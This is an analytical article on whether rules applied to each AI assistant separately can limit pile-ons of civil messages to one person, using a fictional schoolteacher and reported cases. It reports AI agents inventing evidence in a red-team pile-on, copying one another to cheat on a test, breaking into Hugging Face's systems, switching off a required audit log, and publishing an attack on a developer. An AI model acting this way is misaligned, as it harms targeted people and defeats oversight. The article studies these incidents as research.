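# Pile-on harassment by many users' AI assistants when each one follows its rules

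## What is a pile-on, and how can it hurt when every message is acceptable?

A pile-on, also called dogpiling, occurs when many people direct messages or posts at one person, the target, in a short time, whether or not they planned it together. Most writing on pile-ons concerns abuse, where the target receives many threats and slurs that are clearly wrong in themselves. Pile-ons are harder to address when each message is acceptable. Suppose that several thousand people each ask an AI assistant to send one civil message to the same person, and that every assistant follows its rules on tone, honesty and frequency. The target still gets several thousand messages. The question is whether rules that apply to each assistant separately can limit that total and, if they cannot, who could.

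Two related terms overlap with "pile-on". In brigading, someone sends a group from one place, such as a forum thread, to pile onto a target somewhere else or flood it with votes or abuse reports. Mass contact is a broader, neutral term for many people writing to or calling one recipient about the same matter. It includes both a letter-writing drive to save a library and a pile-on that arrives by email.

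The definition of a pile-on used here leaves out tone and motive, though some others include them. The Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, discusses group harassment in its final report, *Modernising Communications Offences* (2021). There, the messages have to be "harassing in nature", so several thousand polite emails would not qualify. The campaign group Sex Matters objected, in its reply to the Commission's consultation, that a pile-on "can simply be lots of people disagreeing with one person or an organisation". That is true, and this section is about pile-ons of that kind.

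### How a pile-on forms

In an organised campaign, someone picks the target and asks others to write. The Law Commission illustrates this with a fictional MP, Ruby, who calls for an end to the gender pay gap and receives thousands of emails, tweets and comments within 48 hours. Many of the tweets come from readers of a thread on the forum 4chan, where a man named Oscar has posted slogans and urged the others to teach her a lesson, a practice known as brigading. The Epilepsy Society, a British charity, told the Commission about a real attack from May 2020, in which Twitter users urged one another to spam people who have epilepsy with flashing images.

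Other people see a pile-on under way and join it. In the Commission's example, Naomi never saw Oscar's thread, but she reads the abuse Ruby is getting and adds some of her own. Mohammed, a political commentator, also knows about the abuse, and he sends Ruby a slightly patronising tweet with a link to his article on unequal pay. His tweet is ordinary criticism, but he joins the pile-on in the sense that he knows Ruby is under one when he writes to her.

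Some people contribute to a pile-on without knowing that anyone else is writing, as the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, warned the Commission. They are independent only in the sense that none of them acts on another's prompting, since they may all have read the same thing on the same afternoon. In 2013 a woman at an airport tweeted a joke about AIDS to her 170 followers, and tens of thousands of outraged replies followed, as the psychologist Takuya Sawaoka recounts in *Can Online Viral Outrage Change Hearts and Minds*, an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. The Carnegie UK Trust, a charitable foundation, pointed out to the Commission that one comment can trigger a pile-on once a platform's algorithm promotes it to a wider audience.

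The Commission classifies pile-ons only as coordinated or uncoordinated, so the uncoordinated category includes both people who knowingly join in and people who don't know others are writing. This difference matters for AI assistants because it affects what they can learn from a request. A user following a campaign may paste its wording into the request, and a user who has watched a pile-on grow may mention it. If the user thought of writing independently, the request contains no clue. A pile-on can include all three kinds of user.

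### A teacher and 3,000 assistants

A personal assistant, or assistant, is an AI system that acts for one user and can send messages on their behalf. If the user tells it to email a stranger and disagree with her, it finds her address, drafts the email, may show the user the draft, and sends it from the user's account. The provider is the company or project that runs assistants for many users.

An assistant acts within its constraints when everything it does complies with its provider's rules. The relevant rules here are per-assistant rules, which can be checked from what one assistant sees and does. Examples include bans on threats, insults, false names, the use of a private address, and a second email to a stranger who has not answered the first. A provider can check any of these with the user's request, the draft and the user's own sent mail, without knowing what other users' assistants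 did.

This case and its numbers are fictional. A post goes viral that quotes a schoolteacher saying, for instance, that she sets no homework. Within a day, 3,000 people read the post, disagree with her, and each have an assistant email her one objection. Nobody organises them, and none of them knows how many others are writing. Five providers carry the emails, in shares of 1,200, 750, 600, 300 and 150. Every email is courteous and truthful and gives the sender's real name. No assistant writes to her twice.

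She can handle 50 such emails a day, which take 25 minutes to read at 30 seconds each. Reading the 3,000 that arrive in one day would take 25 hours, so she couldn't get through them that day even if she never slept or replied. At 50 a day, she would need two months to handle them all. The smallest provider's 150 emails alone are three times her daily limit.

An inspector who checked each of the 3,000 emails against the per-assistant rules would pass them all. A collective limit on how much all assistants together can send one recipient in a given period would catch the problem, but the example has none. If the limit were 50 emails a day, the wave would exceed it by a factor of 60.

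In this example, the senders are 3,000 real people, not a Sybil attack (one party posing as many separate users or agents), and none of them is rude. Any harm to the teacher would therefore come from the number of emails rather than their content. There is limited evidence on whether the number of messages alone can cause harm.

### Whether number hurts apart from content

One of the Law Commission's examples is the experience of Jess Phillips, then Labour MP for Birmingham Yardley. At the end of May 2016, after she helped launch a campaign against sexist bullying online, strangers flooded her Twitter account with messages about raping her. Some were threats, while in others, according to LabourList's *Jess Phillips hit by 600 rape tweets in one night* (2016), people told her that they would not rape her. The wave seems to have begun when she replied to one person who had made that remark,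 according to HuffPost UK's *MP Hits Out After Twitter Trolls Send Her Hundreds Of 'Rape' Messages*.

Counts of the messages vary. Phillips tweeted at the time about "600 odd notifications talking about my rape in one night". The NZ Herald put the notifications at around 5,000. In a later account published in the South China Morning Post, she said she had stopped counting the threats at 600, and described thousands of comments from people who wrote that they wouldn't even rape her. Nobody seems to have published an independent count, so the safest estimate is at least hundreds and perhaps thousands.

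Taken literally, a message saying that the sender would not rape Phillips denies any intention to attack her, so a filter that looks only for threats might well let it through. To explain why the denial did not reassure her, Phillips told the BBC that she does not walk down the street telling people she is not going to mug them. Oppenheim (2016), in *Labour MP Jess Phillips receives '600 rape threats in one night'*, quotes a second explanation, that the senders wrote as if rape were something they would do to a person they liked.

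The number of messages clearly doesn't explain all of this harm. Even one such message is degrading, and no sensible provider would class it as civil, so the case cannot isolate the effect of numbers. But two parts of Phillips's account do depend on numbers. She described "the attack of a pack", and a pack requires many senders. She also couldn't rely on blocking, which works against a single harasser. HuffPost UK reports her saying of her harassers, "I could never block them". The schoolteacher has the same difficulty, because each of her 3,000 senders has written once and does not mean to write again, so blocking them would come too late.

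Refuge, a charity for survivors of domestic abuse, told the Law Commission that group harassment often leads survivors to reduce their presence online. English PEN, which campaigns for free expression, was wary of a new criminal offence but agreed that pile-ons make a platform unusable for the target and force many people off it. The Commission thought a pile-on could arguably do more damage than one harasser, because a single person would struggle to match its "persistence and escalation". All of this evidence concerns abuse. The evidence about unusable platforms applies fairly well to polite messages, because a large number of unwanted messages can bury the wanted ones whatever their tone, but the evidence about fear applies much less.

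Large numbers of messages need not come from large numbers of people, and here the Turing Institute gave the Commission some arithmetic. Fifty trolls each send a target one message, and each also shares and replies to the others' messages. The Institute arrived at close to 2,500 messages and replies, for what is probably a few minutes' work. The sum is easy to reconstruct if each troll responds once to each of the other 49:

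50 + (50 × 49) = 2,500

With n accounts working this way, the total is n + n(n − 1), or n², messages. Doubling the number of accounts therefore quadruples the messages, and 55 accounts would produce 3,025, more than the 3,000 assistants do. The Institute added that one person may control many of the accounts, so the number of people involved could be even smaller.

This arithmetic describes how messages multiply, not how much each one hurts, so it isn't evidence that harm grows quadratically. It also depends on a public platform, where participants can answer one another in the target's sight. The emails to the teacher don't multiply this way, because 3,000 senders produce 3,000 emails. On a public platform, the messages a target has to live with can far outnumber the people sending them.

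Sawaoka and his colleague Benoît Monin came closest to a controlled test, in six experiments with 3,377 participants. Stanford University's *When moral outrage goes viral, it can come across as bullying* (2018) summarises the work. The researchers showed participants an offensive post and some angry reactions to it, and varied how many people appeared to be reacting.

Pacific Standard's *Moral Outrage Can Backfire When It Goes Viral* describes the first experiment, in which 397 adults saw a post where a white woman wore black tape on her face and joked about fitting in at her historically black college. (The pseudonymous science blogger Neuroskeptic, in *Bad Mobs of Good People*, gives the number as 390.) Participants read either two or ten replies condemning the post, then rated either the first or the last commenter on how far that person was in the wrong, a bully, praiseworthy and a good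 person. They judged the same commenter more harshly when there were ten replies than when there were two. This held even for the first commenter, who, like the sender of the first email to the schoolteacher, could not have known that anyone would follow.

Another experiment, with 602 adults, used a photograph of a woman making an obscene gesture beside a sign asking for silence and respect at Arlington National Cemetery. Some participants saw two negative comments and some saw ten. Others saw a single angry comment with an upvote from one or nine other users. Participants again thought less of a commenter whose remarks many others had echoed. The upvotes are the most interesting part of the design because they change the number of people behind a comment without changing its words. Ten comments, by contrast, might include a nastier sentence than two do. However, Pacific Standard gives one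 overall result for both kinds of echo, so its account doesn't show how large the effect of upvotes alone was.

The effect is modest but recurred across the studies. Neuroskeptic puts it at roughly 0.4 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, with a Cohen's d of 0.3 to 0.4, so the average rating moved by about a third of the usual spread between participants. According to Stanford University, participants had less sympathy for an offender with ties to a white supremacist organisation but still saw the mass of replies as bullying. Sympathy for the offender accounted for the effect. The sympathy disappeared when Sawaoka and Monin asked participants to write a condemning reply of their own first. People who took part in the outrage continued to think well of themselves, even as onlookers thought less of them. Something similar would presumably happen with the teacher, since each of her 3,000 correspondents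 remembers one reasonable email.

None of this measures harm to a target, because the experiments included only onlookers who judged commenters. The replies they judged were angry, while the teacher's emails are civil. Sawaoka and Monin did establish that ordinary people judge the same remark differently depending on how many others make it. Sawaoka concluded that "individually praiseworthy actions may cumulatively result in an unjust outcome". That fits the teacher's day fairly well, but it describes how the result looks from outside. Her emails are also private, so there may be no onlookers to sympathise.

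The same two researchers later tested whether a larger number of angry replies persuades more people, in seven studies with 3,406 participants, according to The Psychologist. Sawaoka writes in his essay for SPSP that more replies made participants angrier at the offending post but also more sympathetic to its author. The two feelings seem to have offset each other, since participants who saw many replies were no readier to condemn or punish the author than those who saw a couple. This weakens the defence that more replies persuade more onlookers, but that defence matters only for public outrage, since a polite email to a teacher may be meant only for her to read.

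### How harm may grow with the count

If the number of messages can hurt someone, we also need to know how the harm grows as that number rises. Let H(n) be the harm that n messages do to one recipient in a day. We distinguish three possible shapes for H, because a limit on messages would affect the harm quite differently under each.

Harm may grow in proportion to the number of messages, so that H(n) = cn for some constant c and every message adds the same amount. The teacher's reading time grows this way, because each email takes 30 seconds to read. Tsachi Keren-Paz, a law professor who answered the Law Commission's consultation, described pile-on abuse as "additive", which fits this pattern, though he offered no measurements.

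Alternatively, harm may begin only past a threshold. Up to some number of messages, the recipient copes and H(n) stays close to zero. Beyond that number, she can no longer cope, and she might stop opening her mail and miss a message from a worried parent. In the example, the threshold is set at 50. Stanford University quotes Monin's remark that "at some point sympathy kicks in", which suggests a kind of threshold, but one in the minds of onlookers.

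Doubling the messages may also more than double the harm. A backlog alone can cause this. Suppose the teacher, who reads 50 emails a day, also receives ten ordinary ones a day from parents and colleagues. She reads everything in order of arrival, and the objections all arrive at once. The backlog then shrinks by 40 emails a day, so 3,000 objections create a backlog that lasts 75 days. In that time 750 ordinary emails arrive and wait 30 days on average, for a total delay of 22,500 email-days. With 1,500 objections, the backlog lasts 37.5 days and delays 375 ordinary emails by 15 days on average, for a total of 5,625 email-days. Doubling the objections therefore quadruples the total delay, because twice as many ordinary emails wait twice as long.

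In practice, she would skim, or select everything with the homework post in the subject line and delete it, so the two-thousandth email would burden her far less than the tenth. Harm may therefore level off once the recipient has given up reading. Discussing Naomi's comment, the Law Commission wrote that the marginal harm of each message "does not necessarily diminish" after a high volume has already arrived. The Commission was rightly cautious, denying that harm must level off without claiming that it accelerates. It cited no data, and it had in mind a sexual taunt, which can wound however many others precede it, so its point may not apply to a three-thousandth polite remark about homework.

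The evidence does not settle which shape is right. Sawaoka and Monin compared small counts with larger ones, typically two replies with ten, and a straight line, a step and a rising curve can all fit two points. Neuroskeptic suggests that the effect could be bigger with a bigger mob, which is a reasonable guess. The Criminal Bar Association told the Law Commission that a pile-on "by definition becomes more harmful" as it goes on and more people take part, but this is an assertion, and it fits all three shapes. Some weaker claims are defensible. Reading time grows in proportion to the count for as long as the recipient keeps reading, everyone can handle only so much in a day, and targets of abusive pile-ons say that the volume itself drove them offline. A faster-than-proportional rise is plausible for delay, but nobody quoted here has measured whether distress rises that way.

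Because it is uncertain how harm grows with the number of emails, it is also uncertain how much a limit would help. Suppose a rule cuts the teacher's 3,000 emails to 1,500. If harm is proportional to the count, she is spared half of it, about twelve and a half hours of reading. If harm rises with the square of the count, as the delay does, she is spared three quarters. If harm depends only on whether she can cope, the rule doesn't help, since 1,500 is still thirty times her capacity. At 50 emails a day, the choice between these views hardly matters, because the reading takes 25 minutes, she can handle it, and no backlog forms.

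## Has this happened with AI assistants?

A brief search of the news up to 1 December 2026 found no case in which many real users' assistants each followed their rules but together overwhelmed someone with messages. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the recipient might not know that assistants were involved. The schoolteacher with 3,000 emails would see 3,000 real names and probably assume that annoyed readers had typed the emails themselves, unless the emails disclosed that assistants had written them.

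Some recorded cases come fairly close to this. One professor received dozens of mostly polite emails from AI agents that different people had set up, and members of the public using AI seem to have flooded government offices with requests. Other cases fit less well because they involve a false accusation, a target that isn't a person, or messages that all came from a single operator.

### Forty emails to one professor

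iLands is a platform where people set up AI agents that then work on the internet largely by themselves. Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, reports that in September 2026 these agents were emailing journalists, lawyers and academics to offer small services for a fee, which could pay for the computing the agents need. Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who works on AI consciousness, told Koebler that he had received approximately 40 such emails in a week. Nearly all of them began by mentioning his research. Some only asked him questions, but most wanted a donation or paid work. The writer of Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) got half a dozen in two days.

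Many of these emails seem acceptable on their own. DB Pro, which makes database software, published one that named the firm's competitors, offered a research brief for $20, promised "no follow-up spam" and was signed as the work of an AI agent. The recipient could not fault the targeting. In *When the Senders Are Machines*, Kgomo describes another that made a specific criticism of a publishing tool, disclosed that it came from an AI and ended "no is a complete answer". But even if an agent keeps its promise not to write again, the recipient may hear from a different agent an hour later.

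Kaixin Tang, the founder of iLands, apologised to Sebo and said a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible. If many agents need money and look for someone who might care about AI minds, a professor who publishes on the subject is an obvious choice. Tang added an unsubscribe option and said iLands was considering rate limits and checks for duplicate contact across agents.

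This case differs from the teacher's because most of the agents were raising money for their own running costs, while her correspondents' assistants pass on what a user wants to say. It is also unclear how many people owned the agents that sent the 40 emails, since one person can run several. The total was also small. At 30 seconds an email, as in the teacher's example, Sebo's 40 would take 20 minutes to read, spread over a week.

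### Floods of requests to government

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) deals with much larger numbers of people. It defines agentic flooding as a surge in the volume or complexity of requests to a government service that is caused by AI agents and substantially strains the service. The paper counts consumer chatbots as agents, so the definition covers a person who has a chatbot draft a complaint and then files it herself.

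They attribute such surges mostly to reduced effort. People tend to make a request when they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort, and AI makes it easier to understand the rules and write the text, so people make requests that previously weren't worth the trouble. Earlier technology had similar effects. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%. The same reasoning applies to the teacher. Some of her 3,000 correspondents would presumably not have contacted her if they had needed to find her address and write the email themselves.

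Schmitz and colleagues looked for real cases in 12 countries and 13 areas of government, from courts to public consultations. A language model with web search proposed 2,288 candidate services. Each case had to meet three conditions: a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and a public statement from an official or a reputable outside source that attributed the change to AI. A human reviewer checked every case in the final dataset. Only 84 cases qualified, in 11 jurisdictions. Government officials said AI was involved in 58 of them (69%), and outside sources alone said so in the other 26. Justice and legal services accounted for 19 cases, regulatory complaints for ten, and benefits and social protection for nine.

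In 87% of the cases, language models easily produced legally sophisticated text. People generally did the rest by hand, and the researchers saw no sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own. So the dataset mostly covers people who used AI to write drafts. A personal assistant that also sent the message would remove one more step.

The researchers coded 50 cases as a rise in the number of requests and 76 as a rise in their complexity. Both rose in 42 cases, so only eight involved number alone. Length was often the bigger problem. In the German social courts, some letters ran to over 4,000 pages. The teacher's emails are short, so we can learn little about her case from the evidence on long and complicated filings.

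In most of the cases, ordinary users acted in good faith. Some individuals cheated, for instance by using AI-generated medical certificates to seek disability benefits in Brazil. A few cases involved organised campaigns that mass-submitted freedom-of-information requests or challenges to voters' registrations. The good-faith cases most resemble the teacher's. Each claimant may be entitled to file a claim, need not know about the others, and alone adds little to the backlog.

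It is harder to establish whether AI caused the surges. Some German social courts largely attribute a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI-generated claims, but Schmitz and colleagues warn that their own data cannot show whether AI is the cause or how common flooding is. Only 25 of their 84 cases include figures over time, and some of those figures began rising before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. They counted a case only if someone had publicly blamed AI, so they probably missed many real cases and may have included some false ones.

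The researchers defend the dataset by arguing that any other explanation would require officials and outside observers, across many countries and services, to have made the same mistake independently. This is reasonable, but officials in different countries read the same news about AI and may all blame AI when a backlog grows. Officials can sometimes recognise generated text in what they receive, so AI probably did play some part in many of these surges, but how much of the increase it accounts for is unknown.

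Governments explicitly responded in 56% of the cases, usually with something narrow or non-binding, such as guidance on using AI. In 21 cases they adopted AI tools, for example to analyse large numbers of public comments. In 14 they responded by making requests harder or more expensive to submit, or considering it. Japanese authorities blocked some submissions to an energy policy consultation by IP address, and Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. Another 13 cases involved small changes to the service, such as a South Korean tool for checking whether a case number is genuine.

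Schmitz and colleagues expect friction to stop most floods, because it has worked against earlier surges and governments can introduce it quickly. But fees and in-person appointments deter poor and less digitally literate people most. Hiring staff or redesigning a service avoids this problem but takes money and time, sometimes years. They therefore recommend that governments find out now which services are exposed, clarify which responses are legal, and build identity checks into the most vulnerable services. These checks would let an office cap each claimant's requests. A cap wouldn't help the teacher, because each of her correspondents wrote only once.

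The strain on governments has so far been moderate, but that is only partly reassuring for a private person, because every recipient in the dataset was an institution. German and Japanese authorities dismissed consultation responses in batches. The teacher could also delete her emails in bulk, but she couldn't charge a fee or hire someone to read them.

### A pile-on that spread from agent to agent

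Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a pile-on in which agents joined without their users asking them to, whereas in the government cases each person decided to write. The researchers ran their tests on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a human. The agents could post in a public forum, message one another and trade goods. A timer activated them every few minutes, so they could act without new instructions.

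In one test, the researcher playing the attacker prompted a forum post falsely claiming that a particular agent was behaving suspiciously, and also prompted some early support for it. Other agents then began to treat the claim as credible. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. Some agents made up evidence, including an allegation that the target had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes.

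The agent that posted the accusation, which its user had neither written nor approved, wrote 108 of the comments. The other 41 agents averaged fewer than five each. The platform already placed limits on individual agents, including a 30-minute delay between posts, caps on tool use and restricted access for agents with low reputation scores. These limits did not prevent the pile-on, and the voting used to set reputation scores made it worse because upvotes made the accusation more visible.

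This is good evidence that agents acting for different people can converge on one target when they can see one another's posts, but weaker evidence about civil messages. A deliberate attacker started the pile-on, and it grew through invented evidence, so a rule against false statements would have stopped much of it. The same rule would allow every email to the teacher. The target was also another agent, so the test could not measure distress. And the agents could read the growing thread, whereas an assistant drafting the two-thousandth private email to the teacher sees none of the previous 1,999.

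### How agents copy one another

Visibility also mattered in a larger episode outside the laboratory. In May and June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing discovered they could edit a few small German wikis and used them to share answers to a timed test. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) analysed 5,929 edits from 1,201 usernames in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*. When agents chose among the pages they could see in the list of recent edits, they picked each page roughly in proportion to its share of that list. A page with a fifth of the last 100 edits received about a fifth of these choices.

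Recent activity drew agents far more than past popularity did. Among pages with similar numbers of previous writers, one with ten recent edits attracted newcomers about eight times as often as one with a single recent edit. Each new edit put the page back at the top of the list, where the next agent would see it. De Marzo and colleagues simulated agents that started a new page 26% of the time and otherwise picked one of the last 100 edits at random. In the simulation, 2.8% of pages attracted at least 20 agents, compared with 3.1% on the real wiki. The match is close for such a simple model, although the logs record only what was visible to each agent, not what it read.

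These agents were trying to help one another, had no target, and were not anyone's personal assistants. But an assistant that is free to choose which public threads to join might follow the same rule. A thread criticising one person could then grow because others had just posted in it, even if no agent had anything against that person.

Something similar may have happened in July 2026, when agents from the same OpenAI testing system broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson cites an agent that reasoned it should carry on because of "peers doing it". Anderson adds that the agents that found the group's message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so it is hard to tell how much their peers influenced them.

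Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, examines a related problem, in which agents exchange messages that look harmless individually but together lead one of them to break a rule. The method is to delete messages and see whether the agent still favours the forbidden action. Let M be the full set of messages and h(M) the strength of the agent's support for the action after it reads them. Each message i then gets two scores:

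necessity: δᵢ = h(M) − h(M without i)

sufficiency: sᵢ = h(i alone) − h(no messages)

A message's necessity is the support lost when it is removed, and its sufficiency is the support it provides alone. If three messages make the same point, each may be sufficient but none necessary, because removing one leaves the other two. Chidichimo calls this redundancy.

In a simulated software task, agents had to keep an audit log switched on but sometimes turned it off. Of the 485 violations that qualified for analysis, 61% were redundant, and deleting the single most necessary message in those cases still left a violation rate of 93%. Across all 485, deleting a chosen group of messages (2.7 on average) reduced the rate from 98% to 9%. A second simulated task produced no violations in 1,800 decisions, so the problem depends on the setting.

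The teacher's emails fit this scheme only in part. No single email is necessary, since the other 2,999 would still overwhelm her. But no single email is sufficient either, since it takes 51 to exceed her daily limit, and 2,950 would have to be removed to bring her back within it. The harm also differs, because Chidichimo's messages change an agent's decision, while the emails use up a person's time.

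### One agent, or one operator with many

The best-known attack by an AI agent on a named person came from a single agent rather than a crowd. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun published a 1,100-word attack on Scott Shambaugh after he rejected code it had submitted to matplotlib, a widely used software library. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reports that the agent's anonymous operator later came forward and denied ordering the post or reading it before publication. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted autonomously, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI.

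The harm came from what the post said, and a collective limit of 50 messages a day would have let the post through. The operator switched among models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. In a pile-on, a provider trying to count the emails to the teacher would have a similar problem, because it sees only the ones its own assistants send.

One person running many agents can make it look to the target like a pile-on. In a comment on Shambaugh's post, someone who signs as Miss Kitty says she deleted a social media page after a stalker programmed 300 bots to insult her. Her story is unverified. In another of Microsoft Research's tests, one attacker posed as three agents, a small Sybil attack, and many of the agents they contacted disclosed information because the three seemed to confirm one another's story.

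Some operations by a single group also rely on tasks that look harmless separately. Anderson recounts how a hacking group divided a spying campaign into harmless-looking pieces and gave them to different copies of Anthropic's Claude. Even the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack were all running in tests by one company, OpenAI, although it had not told them to attack anyone.

In cases like these, finding the operator identifies someone who can stop the whole operation. A platform that traced the 300 bots to one stalker could remove them all for that reason alone, but the teacher's correspondents have no common operator.

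## Can a rule that each assistant obeys separately limit the total?

There is no common operator to stop the 3,000 emails and nobody is counting the total, so the teacher's only protection is the rules that each assistant follows. Every email in the example complied with the rules. A stricter or cleverer rule might protect the teacher better, but how much better depends almost entirely on what an assistant can observe about the others.

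### A model of the problem

Let N be the number of assistants whose users want to write to the same recipient on the same day. Assistant i has an observation oᵢ, which contains everything it can use to decide: the user's request, the draft, the user's sent mail and anything it can look up. A per-assistant rule r turns this observation into an action aᵢ = r(oᵢ), the number of messages that the assistant sends. The recipient's total is

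T = a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N

The collective limit is a ceiling B, so the aim is T ≤ B. For the teacher, N = 3,000 and B = 50.

A rule that forbids all messages meets any ceiling. We exclude it by adding the lone-sender requirement, under which an assistant must send the message if its user is the only person who wants to write. One civil email takes 30 seconds of the teacher's time, and an assistant that refused to send it would be useless for contacting strangers. The rule we want must meet both the ceiling and the lone-sender requirement without anyone knowing N beforehand.

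### A cap on each assistant

The obvious rule is a cap of c messages a day from each assistant to any one recipient. Adding up the caps gives

T ≤ cN

and the total reaches this bound whenever every assistant uses its full allowance. In the example c is already 1, so the cap guarantees only that the teacher receives no more than 3,000 emails. To bring the bound down to 50, c would have to be 1/60, and an assistant cannot send a sixtieth of an email.

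A rule could limit each assistant to one email every 60 days, which would hold 3,000 users' assistants to an average of 50 emails a day. But that cap doesn't control when people write, and all 3,000 can use their allowance on the same afternoon. Since each of them writes only once, even a cap of one email a decade wouldn't prevent this.

A cap on messages per person stops one person from sending a hundred. It also helps on public platforms, where a cap of one message each would have cut the output of the Turing Institute's 50 trolls from about 2,500 messages to 50. But the total still grows with the number of senders, so a cap doesn't help when there are too many of them.

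### Why a cleverer rule does no better

Suppose that one of the 3,000 users is called Amina. The following argument compares her assistant's position on two different days.

1. On a quiet day, Amina reads the homework post and is the only person who wants to write to the teacher. Her assistant has some observation o.
2. On the day of the wave, 2,999 other people want to write too. Their emails go to the teacher's inbox, which Amina's assistant cannot read, so its observation is again o.
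3. The rule depends only on the observation, so r(o) is the same on both days.
4. The lone-sender requirement makes r(o) = 1 on the quiet day. The assistant therefore also sends the email on the day of the wave.
5. The same reasoning applies to each of the other 2,999 assistants, so T = 3,000.

Conversely, if a rule keeps the total to 50 messages on the day of the wave, at least 2,950 assistants send nothing. By step 3, each of those assistants would also refuse if its user were the only person writing. Any rule must therefore either block nearly everyone's harmless lone message or let the total exceed the ceiling.

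Computer scientists call this an indistinguishability argument. It applies however intelligent the assistant is, so better judgment of tone or consequences wouldn't help. Giving each assistant different instructions wouldn't help either, because the argument compares each assistant with itself on another day.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, make a similar argument about an inspector who can test how an agent responds in any situation but cannot look inside the agent. If the agent's memory holds L entries, each with k possible values, they construct an agent that passes through kᴸ + L − 1 different situations. An inspector who runs fewer tests misses at least one. Two agents could then differ only in the missed situation, where one does something dangerous and the other doesn't. The inspector gets the same answers from both, so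 reaches the same verdict on both and is wrong about one. With ten entries of ten values each, ruling out this error takes over ten billion tests. An inspector could in principle run them all, but Amina's assistant has no test to run, because nothing it can observe depends on how many others are writing.

The second step is the weakest, because an assistant's observations sometimes do contain clues that a wave is under way. Amina's assistant might find that the post has two million views, or she might paste in wording from a campaign. Leaving aside whether an assistant should guess what others will do, a rule could require it to refuse whenever it finds a sign of a wave. For the teacher to receive only 50 emails, 2,950 of the 3,000 assistants, or 98.3%, would have to find such a sign. The rule would also block lone senders unless their assistants rarely found one. A view count is a poor sign,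 because a post with two million views might prompt three emails or three thousand.

### Drawing lots

Assistants could instead decide at random. If each one sends its email with probability 1/60, the teacher receives 50 on average.

If assistants decide at random whether to send a message, a rule can limit the average total, but only by also withholding messages from lone senders. Let p be the probability that a lone sender's message goes through. An assistant sees the same thing when its user is part of a wave, so each of the wave's N messages also goes through with probability p, and the average total is pN. Keeping that average within the ceiling B requires p ≤ B/N, which for the teacher is 1/60. Even at that maximum, Amina's assistant would withhold her email 59 times out of 60 on a day when she was the only sender.

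The right probability also depends on N, the number of people who want to write, which no assistant knows. If N is only 50, all the emails would fit under the ceiling, but at a probability of 1/60, fewer than one is sent on average, and there is a 43% chance that none is. If N is 30,000, the teacher receives about 500.

Even when N is exactly 3,000, the rule controls only the average total. The actual total varies with a standard deviation of about 7 and exceeds 50 on roughly 46% of such days. Lowering the probability to 1/85 reduces the average to about 35 and the chance of exceeding 50 to just under 1%. That may be good enough in practice, but the chance never reaches zero, and a lone sender now succeeds, on average, only once in 85 attempts.

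These figures are for assistants that draw their random numbers independently. If they all used the same source, such as the date, they would all make the same decision. The average would still be 50, but the teacher would get all 3,000 emails on one day in 60 and none on the others.

A gentler version delays emails instead of discarding them. Each assistant picks one of the next 60 days at random and sends its email then. If 3,000 people decide to write on the same day, the teacher gets about 50 emails a day for two months. She gets more than 50 on nearly half of those days, but usually only a few more, and she can catch up on quieter days. However, a lone sender also waits a month on average, even though there is no pile-on to spread out. People might accept that delay for an opinion about homework but not for a question about tomorrow's lesson. With 30,000 senders, the teacher would still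 get about 500 emails a day.

### Reading a public count

On an open platform, an assistant can often see how many people have already replied. What it observes then depends on the number of other senders, so the indistinguishability argument fails at step 2. Each assistant could follow a rule to reply only if there are fewer than 50 replies. If each reply appears before the next assistant looks, exactly 50 of the 3,000 are posted, and the rule doesn't affect a lone sender.

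Email offers no such count. Only the teacher and the company that runs her mailbox can see how many messages have arrived.

Even a public count fails if it lags behind. Let k be the largest number of assistants that can check the count before the first one's reply appears in it. In the worst case, the count stands at 49 when k assistants check it, and all of them reply. The total is then

T = B − 1 + k

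If 3,000 replies were spread evenly over a day, about two would arrive each minute. If the count were ten minutes out of date, k would be about 21 and the total could reach 70. If all 3,000 assistants checked at the same moment, they would all see a count of zero and reply.

Assistants can allow for unseen replies by stopping early. Each one replies only if the count is at most B − k, so that even k unseen replies cannot take the total past B. If B is 50 and k is 10, assistants stop once the count passes 40. This works only if someone knows k and k is no larger than B. Replies to a viral post tend to arrive in a burst, when k is largest and hardest to estimate.

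A public count can also be wrong or open to abuse. It may omit private messages and replies posted elsewhere. In a Sybil attack, someone with 50 fake accounts could post 50 trivial replies and shut out every genuine critic. Without such a rule, a visible count may attract more senders, since the OpenAI agents on the German wikis tended to go to pages with many recent edits.

### Permits handed out in advance

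Suppose someone issues 50 permits a day for writing to the teacher, and each assistant sends an email only if it holds one. The total then can't exceed 50 a day, however many people want to write, and no assistant needs to know about the others.

This is consistent with the indistinguishability argument because permits don't meet the lone-sender requirement. If Amina has no permit, her assistant refuses even when she is the only sender. The issuer could avoid this by handing out permits on request until they run out, so that a lone sender always gets one. But the issuer would then be counting requests from all the assistants, which is a collective limit rather than a rule each assistant applies separately.

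With a fixed rota, nobody would have to hand out turns each day, because each assistant could work out from a public list when its user's turn comes to write to the teacher. But the rota has to include everyone who might write, not only those who do. If 100 million people had assistants, 50 turns a day would give each person one turn every two million days, or about every 5,500 years. Someone would also have to check identities, or one person could register many times to get extra turns.

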